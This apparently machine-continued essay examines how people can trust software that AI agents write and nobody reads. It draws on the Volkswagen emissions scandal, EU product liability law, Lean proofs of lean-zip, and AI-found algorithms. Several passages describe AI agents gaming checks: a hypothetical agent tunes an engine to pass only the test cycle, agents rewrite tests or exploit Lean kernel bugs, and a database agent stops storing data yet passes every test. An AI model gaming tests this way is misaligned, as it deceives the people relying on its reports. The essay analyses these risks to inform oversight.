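CurveDiff is seriously limited because the researchers knew what to look for. It would miss the Fiat timer or a detector based on speed or engine force instead of distance. The study also came out well after Volkswagen had confessed. It shows that experts can recover a hidden mechanism without source code, but these experts started with a known culprit and thousands of pages of somebody else's documentation.

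### Who decided to cheat

The curves are strong evidence of what the software was for, since there is no reason for a noise setting to depend on whether a car is following an American emissions test. The firmware is much weaker evidence of who knew about the detector, and it can't show who asked for it or approved it. Bosch's copyright is on the function sheets, but the statement of facts attributes the design to Volkswagen employees and an outside engineering company.

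Emails and witness accounts show that Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006. In May, one engineer warned colleagues in writing that the acoustic function, a concept borrowed from Audi, was "pure" cycle-beating and that they absolutely could not use it as it stood. That autumn, other engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

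More evidence came from 2012, when parts began to fail in customers' cars and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. They used a document to explain this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy it. The engineers' solution was to start the cars in road mode and use the steering wheel to detect tests more precisely. A supervisor approved this in April 2013, and Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road, telling customers that the update was an improvement. Contag and colleagues found a steering-wheel check in four images from December 2014, when CARB was already investigating. The date makes an innocent explanation harder to believe, but the approval is on record only because people described it.

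About 40 employees deleted thousands of documents in 2015, but Volkswagen later recovered many of them. The company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and prosecutors charged six executives and employees, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

### If an agent had written the software

Road tests found the excess pollution, an employee's admission and then the firmware revealed its cause, and documents and witnesses showed who had chosen to cheat. People wrote Volkswagen's software and knew what it did, so it can only be inferred how much of this evidence would still be available if an agent had written the software and nobody had read it.

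Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent to make an engine pass FTP-75 with the best possible fuel economy and a filter that lasts 120,000 miles, and lets it run unlimited simulated tests. The agent might write a detector like Volkswagen's. Or it might adjust the engine until it runs clean at the speeds and accelerations that occur in FTP-75 and dirty at most others, without any step that identifies a test.

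The road measurements would work as before, because the instruments measure exhaust regardless of who wrote the software or why.

Investigators could probably still recover the mechanism, because a car has to contain the machine code that runs it. Their job would be easier than it was for Contag and colleagues if the agent had written ordinary source code and the manufacturer had kept it. With only machine code and no function sheets, it would be harder, although they could use AI models to help. The second kind of cheating would be the hardest to recognise, because it has no curves for CurveDiff to find and the settings that cause the pollution might look like ordinary tuning.

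Evidence of intent would be weakened most. If the company kept the agent's instructions and logs, they would replace some of the emails. They might show that a manager knew about the road emissions and released the car anyway. But they might show only that somebody asked for a car that passed the test, and then prosecutors might have nobody guilty to charge. The cars could still be illegal, because the American definition of a defeat device depends on what the design does in normal driving and doesn't mention intent.

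Manufacturers must also give the EPA a detailed description of every element that senses something like speed or temperature in order to change the emission controls, and justify each one. Volkswagen's employees left out the software that detected the test. A company that had never examined its agent's code couldn't honestly say that its list was complete. An agent could compile the list, but the company would need some reason to trust the result.

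Fewer people would also be able to object. Volkswagen engineers protested in 2006 and again over the steering wheel, and an employee finally ended the concealment. They could do this because they knew what the software did. The protests failed for nine years, so this safeguard is unreliable, but a company loses it entirely if its staff don't know what its software does.

### What European courts may demand

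Prosecutors can obtain a company's emails, but a person injured by a product usually has much less evidence to work with. The recitals (the explanatory introduction) to the EU's revised law on defective products, published by the Council of the European Union, noted that injured people had struggled to gather evidence. The revised law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, is meant to help. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and software counts as a product. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anybody meant harm.

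The Directive would do little for a Volkswagen owner who had paid too much for a car. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to other property and the loss of personal data, but not damage to the defective product itself. A customer charged twice by a shop would have no claim either.

It would apply if an agent wrote the software for an electric bicycle's charger, nobody at the manufacturer read the code, and the battery caught fire and destroyed a customer's garage.

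| Article | What the court does | When |
|---|---|---|
| 9(1) | Orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has | The customer has shown that the claim is plausible, and the order is necessary and proportionate |
| 9(6) | May require an "easily accessible and easily understandable" presentation | The cost and effort are proportionate |
| 10(2)(a) | Presumes that the charger was defective | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence under 9(1) |
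| 10(4) | Presumes the defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the customer shows that what the court is to presume is likely |

The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. It can't refuse to disclose its code simply because the code is a trade secret, since the court can order measures to keep it confidential.

None of these articles mentions source code or obliges a company to have any. If the manufacturer had only machine code, it could hand that over. The court might then demand an understandable explanation, but the presumption in Article 10(2)(a) refers to disclosure under Article 9(1), not presentation under Article 9(6). The wording alone doesn't make clear whether an incomprehensible answer would count as a failure to disclose. The customer would probably do better with Article 10(4), which was written for technically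 complex cases, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely.

The manufacturer would then have to rebut the presumption, perhaps with tests showing that the charger cuts the power when a battery overheats. That could succeed, but a company that can't explain its own software is badly placed to explain a fire. The Directive therefore makes unreadable code a financial risk without banning it. Nor is it a defence that nobody looked. Article 11 can excuse a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which is a much harder thing to prove than that its own staff hadn't read the code. (Member states may remove even that excuse in some circumstances.)

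## A program proved correct by machine

Volkswagen could cheat the emissions test because a test covers only the cases that somebody runs. In formal verification, someone writes the program's specification in exact notation, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every possible input. Such a proof is probably the strongest reason anyone could have for leaving code unread.

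### An empty list is in order

*claimcheck* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing formal specifications with what people asked for, uses the example of a program that sorts a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, a useless program can meet it in three lines:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

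theorem in_order (xs : List Nat) : (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [mySort]
```

The first line defines a function that returns an empty list whatever numbers it receives. The second is the theorem that no number in the output is larger than one that comes after it. The third is the proof, which Lean accepts because an empty list has nothing out of order. Like StrongDM's `return true`, the function passes its check without doing the task, even though its proof is valid.

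The specification needs a second condition, that the output has the same items as the input. Even that is ambiguous in English, as the possible outputs for the list 3, 1, 3 show:

| Output | In order? | Does every input number appear? | Does each appear as often as in the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

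The first and last conditions together allow only one output for any list of numbers, so nobody has to read the program to know that its answers are right. In Lean the missing condition is just `(mySort xs).Perm xs`. But someone has to notice that it is missing, because Lean has no access to what the person wanted.

The two conditions don't specify which of two orders from the same day comes first, which may matter to a shop that sorts orders by date. They also allow a program that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order, which could take 2.4 quintillion attempts for 20 different numbers.

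### Lean and what people still have to trust

Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013. A person or a model builds a proof out of steps called tactics, such as `simp` above, which simplifies the claim. Pant (2026) compares this to chess in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, because the prover tries a move, sees what remains and backs up if the position is hopeless. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. Nobody needs to trust whoever found the proof, so a language model can safely look for one.

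People do have to trust the kernel, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in it. Either bug would have let a malicious program get a false statement accepted. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of an OpenAI model, according to Lean's release notes (2026). The second became known after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report.

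Other programmers have written independent kernels, so a bug in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with another. One of these, nanoda, didn't have the second bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit that bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Lean (2026) later acknowledged in release notes. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made Lean display a bogus proof as checked.

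An honest prover is unlikely to hit such bugs by accident, but agents that rewrite tests to make them pass might exploit them. A team that relies on these agents' proofs should therefore check them with more than one kernel. It should also search for `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean continue past a missing proof with only a warning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) also recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it.

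The proof is about the Lean program, but the computer runs machine code. So besides the specification, people must trust the compiler, which produces C code along the way, and the runtime system, the ready-made code that handles memory and files for every Lean program.

### A compression library in Lean

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and a great many programs include it. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert it. Claude first wrote a readable version in Lean and ran it against zlib's existing tests, which it passed. Claude then stated and proved theorems about it. The last step, still unfinished when de Moura wrote in February, was a faster version with a proof that it matched the readable one.

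With shorter names, the main theorem looks like this:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1073741824) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original, at any compression level. Claude chose the size limit to make the proof easier, not because compression requires it. By June, slides from Lean (2026) showed a version of the theorem in which the library's user sets the limit.

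According to Pant, the conversion took about a week and the proof is 32,000 lines long. Work on the library, now called lean-zip, continued. In *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, CC (2026) counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 merged changes between 19 February and 22 April.

De Moura writes that Claude needed little human guidance, but he doesn't list what anyone read. Nobody had to read the 32,000 lines, since the kernel had checked them. A careful user would still need to read at least the theorem, which guarantees less than it seems to. It would still be true if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, even though the data would be no smaller. It also covers only data that this library compressed. People mostly decompress files made by other software, and some of those files are damaged or malicious. To find out how the library handles such files,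 a user has to look at the project's other theorems, its tests or the code.

A stronger specification would describe the format itself. In October, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the format's published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Anyone relying on that proof has to read the standard or trust that its formal version is accurate.

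### 105 million attempts to break it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip in the spring of 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent would give up if it knew the code was verified. The agent used fuzzing, feeding the program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any crashed it. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 runs, and also wrote 48 files of its own designed to break the program.

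| Part | What the proofs covered | What the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | The round trip and related properties | No memory faults |
| ZIP archive reader | Nothing | A crash |
| Lean's runtime system | Nothing, since the proofs assume that it works | A buffer overflow |

Both faults involve a 156-byte ZIP file that states a false size for its contents. If the stated size is several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the archive reader tries to allocate that much memory and the program crashes. If it is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the total is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and may write far more data than they can hold, which is the kind of fault attackers use to take over programs.

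Neither fault contradicts anything Claude had proved. Someone reading the archive reader's code could have caught the first by asking where the size came from. But no one had caught the second by reading the code, which was in every version of Lean up to then.

The absence of memory faults in the verified part is less impressive than it seems, even after so many runs, because Lean prevents most such faults in ordinary code even without proofs. The archive reader had no theorems, and it didn't corrupt memory by itself either. *Keel* (2026) offers a more useful comparison, between two programs that do the same job inside the Linux kernel. On about 64 million altered inputs, the verified one never crashed or hung, while the other turned out to have several bugs.

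A program can have weaknesses even if its proof is perfect. In the *lean-zip* documentation, kim-em warns that the functions for decompressing data piece by piece have no limit on their output. A tiny hostile file could be decompressed correctly and still fill the computer's memory.

### Reading specifications in place of code

Pant's rule is that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof". *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) goes further and argues that people don't need to review the code, because invalid proofs are rejected automatically.

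Agents kept rewriting lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after every change, so nobody had to inspect each version. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports a benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 for a version in Rust. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. Lorica contrasts this with an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test.

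De Moura is right that a proof "cannot be gamed", but a specification can be, as the empty list shows. Honest mistakes in specifications are common too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote an encryption program called FrodoKEM together with its proofs. One routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. The specification contained the same mistake, so every proof passed, but ordinary tests with known answers exposed it.

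People can catch many of the errors in a specification by reading it. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a human review of 300 problems with formal specifications, in which 14 of the specifications turned out to be wrong. Reviewers found 12 of the 14, including nine that proof attempts had missed. In all nine cases, someone had already proved a theorem about the wrong statement. Proof attempts found five, including two that the reviewers had missed.

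The reading also takes skill. In Lean's notation, "and" groups its neighbours more tightly than "implies", so missing brackets can turn a requirement on every item into one that any program meets. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) traces 48 of 80 faulty problems to language traps like this one. A sales manager could check Di Santi's table of discounts, but would probably not spot a missing bracket.

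The assumptions need as much attention as the requirements. Suppose the shop that charged a customer twice for a lamp asks an agent to prove that its `pay` function never charges twice. The payment company's computers aren't part of the program, so the specification must include a model of how they behave. If the model assumes that the company either answers within ten seconds or makes no charge, the faulty function meets the specification and Lean will accept the proof. If the model allows a charge followed by a late answer, no proof exists, and the failed attempt should lead the agent to the misplaced `key` line. The person who deals with the payment company could check that assumption without knowing Python if somebody translated it accurately into English.

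How much reading this saves depends on the project. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that finds the parts of a Lean project a person should still read because they can affect what its main theorems mean. The tool reduced the reading by 99% in a project on prime numbers, but by only 27.3% in one on XMSS, a method for digital signatures, because most of the XMSS project consists of definitions, and a proof can't show that a definition means what its author intended. Business software, with its tax rates and refund rules, is probably more like the XMSS project than the one on prime numbers.

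People may also need to read code that the proofs rely on but don't cover. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs that check the results of untrusted programs. People reviewed all the specifications and found defects, some in published standards. But nobody read the parsers, the unproved code that turns text into a form the checkers can use. Review found a spurious proof that was possible because two trusted components interpreted the same text differently.

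### What is hard to put in a specification

Some requirements are difficult to state exactly, and some can't be stated until people have settled an argument.

Timing is mostly a technical problem. A program that compares a password with the right one, letter by letter, and stops at the first mismatch always gives the correct answer, but it takes slightly longer when the first few letters are right, which can help an attacker guess the rest. De Moura gives a similar example from encryption and says a proof can rule the fault out. For that, the specification has to forbid the running time from depending on the secret, and the proof has to cover code close to the machine, since a compiler could reintroduce the timing difference.

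Usability is harder to specify. The shop wants customers to find the refund button easily. A specification could require the button to be two clicks from the order page, but an agent could meet that requirement with pale grey text on a white background. Each extra rule would exclude one bad design, and the shop would still have to watch some customers use the page.

The difficulty with fairness is choosing the rule. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts ask to pay in instalments, and 80 in the first district and 50 in the second would repay. Even if a program could predict perfectly who would repay, its designers would have to choose between approving exactly those people, which gives approval rates of 80% and 50%, and approving an equal share of applicants in each district. Lean could check a proof that the program follows either rule. De Moura accepts that specifications for things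 like voting systems "encode values", and argues that publishing them at least makes the choice visible. That is an advantage over a rule that appears only in code, if the people affected can read the specification or get someone they trust to explain it.

A specification that covered all of this might be as long as the program, as Gonzalez would predict. De Moura suggests a shortcut. A person and a model write a simple, slow program that is obviously right, then the model writes a fast one and proves that the two always agree. Amazon does something similar with Cedar, its language for access rules, but uses tests instead of proof. It runs about 100 million random tests a night to compare the Lean model with the Rust program that customers use. Under this arrangement, people still read source code, but only the simple version.

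### Proofs at a lower price

Before AI, formal verification took so much work that hardly anyone could do it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The team spent about ten times as long proving the program as designing and writing it, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026).

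The engineer who wrote that post tried the same kind of work with language models in July. The test was a decompression program in Lean, and the theorem set four conditions on a table the program builds. Several models could prove it in about 20 minutes for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change the code to make the proof manageable, and the program ran ten times slower than the standard one. The program was also small, and the engineer wonders whether proofs of larger systems will be much harder.

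Some of that doubt has since gone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs in the process.

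These proofs are about machine code, so nobody has to trust a compiler, and they would work equally well if no readable source code existed. This strongly supports Shavit's view that people can do without readable source code. The specifications also took little work. As *Pre-QED* (2026) explains, nobody wrote new ones, because the libraries already had fuzzing programs. The proofs show that these programs finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no memory fault and no failed check. The guarantee covers only the ways the fuzzing programs use each library. The requirement is also modest, since a pricing program that charged every customer nothing would meet it unless one of the checks concerned the price.

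So cheap proofs have made the most difference where a requirement is short and a failure would be serious. A company that releases a compression library or an access system without a proof can no longer justify that by cost alone. The shop could reasonably ask for a proof that it never charges twice, and leave the retry code unread until something goes wrong. For most of its other software, writing the specification would cost the most. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, but the errors in FrodoKEM and the *AuXSpec* problems support their argument. AI can also draft specifications, but a person still needs to read the draft.

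## Algorithms found by AI: from a correct answer to an understood one

If people only want to run a program, a proof that it works can spare them from reading it. But people also read programs to learn algorithms that they could use elsewhere or improve, and they won't necessarily learn those from a proof. AI has recently found two previously unknown algorithms. Google uses one, a rule a few lines long, throughout its data centres. The other is useless at any size a computer could handle, but it disproved an assumption that computer scientists had relied on for 27 years.

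### Placing jobs on machines

Each job in a data centre needs processor cores and memory, and each machine has a limited amount of both. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, so any cores it still has free are stranded. Google's scheduling program, Borg, has to assign each job to a machine as the job arrives, with no information about which jobs will come next.

Google DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve system to look for a better way to choose. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs. A language model writes variations on them, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats in a loop that resembles natural selection. For the data centres, the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) print the resulting rule in *AlphaEvolve*:

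```python
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Borg first finds the machines with enough room for the job. The function then scores each one, and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Borg's other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and two machines have room:

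| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free cores | 8 | 8 |
| Free memory | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Share of the free cores the job would take | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the free memory the job would take | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Score | −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.875 | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 |

Machine B has the higher score, so it gets the job. A second job that needs 6 cores and 48 gigabytes of memory can then run on machine A. If the first job had gone there, the second would have had to wait, because machine A would have had only 4 cores left and machine B never had enough memory.

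The new rule beat Google's existing one on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, so Google installed it across all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. They chose it over a neural network trained by trial and error because it performed better and because engineers could more easily interpret it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it.

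### What a reader can learn from the rule

Google didn't need anyone to read the rule to get the 0.7%. The simulator predicted the gain, and measurements in the data centres confirmed it. A bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine without room for it, because Borg had already excluded those machines. So Google could probably have treated the rule as one of Shavit's "algorithmic objects", which people test and use without examining how they work.

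Reading it shows how it works, though. The last two terms of the sum favour machines on which the job would take equal shares of the free cores and the free memory. They add up to exactly 2 on those machines and to more on any other. The first two terms favour emptier machines, so a third machine with 80 free cores and 160 gigabytes of free memory would score −2.1 and get the job ahead of machine B. The preference for emptier machines is a little surprising, because a common way to pack things tightly is to fill the fullest container that still has room. The code doesn't show why the opposite suits Google, but an engineer at another company would know to test that preference on their own jobs before copying the rule.

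The reader can also see some limits. The rule leaves out disks, network connections and AI chips, so an engineer who cared about those would have to add terms for them. If a job could request no memory, the function would divide by zero. The names are also slightly misleading, because a "residual" is usually what remains, but here it is the share that the job would take.

Engineers could have learned some of this from a neural network by trying thousands of combinations of its four input numbers and plotting the results. That would be much harder with forty inputs, and the plots wouldn't show which line to change.

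Readable code can also expose a bad evaluator. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to study a procedure that gradually smooths out singularities, such as sharp points and self-crossings on a surface. They wanted a function whose value falls as the procedure advances, which could help prove that the procedure always finishes. In the first few runs, some functions used the number of new pieces the procedure had created. Because that number rises as the procedure advances, a function could use it to fall steadily without measuring the singularity at all. Such a function would score well, but a mathematician who saw the piece count in its short Python code would have reason to be suspicious.

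### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis held

The second algorithm solves 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of a group of on/off switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition involves three switches, as in "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". There are 2^n possible settings for n switches, or about 1.3 million trillion trillion for 100 switches.

Methods faster than trying every setting have existed for decades, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that no algorithm can avoid this growth. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the exact statement: there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case, where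 n is the number of switches. If c were 0.1, ten more switches would double the work.

Researchers used ETH to show that many other problems were hard too. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes ETH. Both run in time 2^(C · n · log log n / √log n), where C is a constant and log n is the number of doublings from 1 to n. Because √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c above zero, but only when n is very large. Even without C, the fraction log log n / √log n is about 1.05 for a thousand switches, so the formula gives no improvement over trying every setting. The fraction falls to about 0.66 for 2^100 switches and 0.13 for 2^10,000.

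### What the companies released and what Lean checked

Both companies released a paper and a proof in Lean. According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts" on Hexagon, the site that hosts it.

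OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand them. For this result, Ryan Williams of MIT brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* invited other theorists to take part.

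The running time in OpenAI's Lean theorem is slightly slower than the one in its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but it is still fast enough to refute ETH. Both Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer. By 6 November Carlos Toledo, working independently, had reported checks that connected the two machine models.

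A person still has to compare the theorem with the claim. Anthropic warns in its documentation, quoted by Novaknown, that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Anthropic kept the file short so that a person could check it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider checked OpenAI's theorem in this way and found that it correctly states the intended result for the slower running time. Someone who only wants to know whether ETH is false can therefore read a short statement and skip the long proof.

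### How the algorithm works

Anthropic's algorithm counts the settings that meet every condition. If the count is zero, there is no solution. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that it first turns the formula into a network of tables. An invented example with three switches shows the general idea. To keep it short, each condition involves only two of them:

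1. x is on, or z is on.
2. x is off, or y is on.
3. y is off, or z is off.

Each condition becomes a table with a 1 for every setting that meets it and a 0 for every setting that doesn't. Multiplying the three entries for a setting gives 1 only if it meets all three conditions, so adding up these products for all eight settings gives the number of solutions. It is also possible to merge the tables for conditions 1 and 2 first, by counting how many positions of x satisfy both:

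| y | z | Positions of x that satisfy 1 and 2 | Is condition 3 met? | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Off | On | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| On | On | 2 | No | 0 |

There are two solutions, and x no longer matters after the merge. In a large network, the order of merging greatly affects how large the tables get, because a merged table needs a row for every combination of the switches it still shares with other tables. Even the best single order produces tables that are far too big.

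Anthropic's algorithm merges tables in more than one order. Two tables that share a switch must have it in the same position, and the algorithm rewrites the checks for this as a sum of terms, some added and some subtracted. Each term has its own merging order that takes little computation, and the total is exact. The algorithm then repeats this on the merged network, level after level.

This also explains the square root in the running time. Each level squares the number of tables, which doubles that number's logarithm, and divides the exponent by √2. After two levels, the logarithm has quadrupled and the exponent has halved, so the exponent is proportional to one over the square root of the logarithm. The factor log log n comes from a separate step for formulas with many conditions per switch.

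### Simpler proofs, limits and new uses

Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own proofs, aiming for simplicity and accepting slower running times. Fortnow advises readers to start with O'Donnell's. O'Donnell's paper also includes a consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed, a faster way to simulate a theoretical machine that can guess. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. A student could now learn why ETH is false without working through either company's paper.

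Other researchers worked out where the algorithms stop being useful. Szeider calculated from the details of OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 switches or conditions, more than any computer could store. The paper doesn't give this number, and nobody could have calculated it from the theorem alone.

Majdoddin did something similar for Anthropic's algorithm. For formulas with as many conditions as switches, the algorithm would beat the best known methods only above about 2^33,858 conditions. He improved several steps and reduced this to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 2^266). He then showed, using a model of the main computational requirements, that no algorithm in a family that includes Anthropic's can offer any gain on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 switches.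 So there is little point in tuning this method further, and a practical algorithm needs a different kind of step.

He also applied the idea to combining tables, a problem unrelated to switches. He had to know how the algorithm worked to do this. For a network of just four tables, the signed sums combine them faster than any method from two older families, provided that some recent results on matrix multiplication hold.

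Some uses of an algorithm don't require understanding how it works. The Cluster Editing problem is to split a network into separate groups by adding or removing at most k links, so that every node in a group is linked to every other node in it. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn any 3-SAT algorithm into one for this problem. Only the 3-SAT algorithm's running time matters, so a faster one would speed up Cluster Editing even if its inner workings were completely unreadable.

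People can find some of the limits from the running time alone. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that the new algorithms aren't known to speed up, mostly because the solution has to be connected. The natural way to express that requirement uses about n log n switches. The extra factor of log n is larger than the √log n that the algorithm saves, so there is no speedup.

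Now that ETH is known to be false, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to a hypothesis from 1990. They prove it equivalent to a weaker form of ETH, in which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. Many of the old results still hold under this hypothesis in a weaker form. Their proof doesn't depend on how the new algorithms work, but whether the hypothesis is safe to assume partly does. Majdoddin shows that one class of algorithms built from similar merges can never run that fast, which is some reason to believe the hypothesis. However, his bound on practical sizes doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm, so an algorithm of another kind might still do better.

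### Could models do the understanding?

Models already do much of the work of simplifying proofs and finding limits. Majdoddin had Claude models search for the proofs, run the calculations and draft the paper, while he chose the questions and decided on every statement. Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas but call ChatGPT "invaluable" for exploring approaches and formalising them. Models may not always need people to choose the direction either, since a Claude model found Anthropic's core algorithm without human input.

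But the models had an explicit algorithm to work from. Majdoddin's calculations depend on the size of the groups at each level and how much computation each merge takes, and a bare statement that ETH is false would not include those details. This is a good reason to have a legible algorithm, but not a reason for a person to read it, since a model can use the details too.

Explanations on request also work better for proofs than for programs. Lean can check a proof that a model has simplified, but not whether an explanation picks out the step that matters. A reader can test that by using the explanation to predict something. For example, if each level squares the number of tables and divides the exponent by √2, the running time should contain the square root of a logarithm, and it does. Likewise, anyone with a calculator can check a model's claim that Google's rule favours emptier machines.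 In both cases the reader needs an exact text and enough skill to compare the explanation with it.

Producing a readable explanation can also take some effort. Novaknown relays a report in *Science* that the first version of OpenAI's proof was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. Ten days is very little for a result this important, and better models may need less. But the delay shows that a model can find a correct proof well before anyone has a version people can follow.

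So the reply rebuts the claim that only people can develop an idea further, but it is less convincing for people who have to decide what to do next. A theorist choosing between spending a year on a faster 3-SAT algorithm and spending it on something else could ask a model for advice, but could judge that advice much better after following Majdoddin's argument about constants. Google's engineers are in a similar position when they decide whether the scheduling rule still suits a new kind of machine.

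### A video for every paper

STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, will require each 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says it added this requirement because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, which are experimental, authors may submit at most five papers, submissions appear publicly under their authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI.

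A video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can read out a script that a model wrote and nobody can interrupt to ask questions. A reviewer would learn more by asking the author what happens to the running time if a problem needs n log n switches. Still, making a video is more demanding than signing off on a change to payment software, which someone can do without being able to explain the change. Authors also have a reason to take the video seriously, since their names are on the paper.

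An author could follow the rule by explaining a proof's main idea and leaving the details to Lean, without making every line readable. Storey similarly suggests that one person should fully understand each AI-generated change, even if the rest of the team doesn't. A software team could adopt the practice by having someone record a short explanation of each important change and answer a colleague's questions about it. That would make sense for code that charges customers' cards, but probably not for an export button that the team can switch off.
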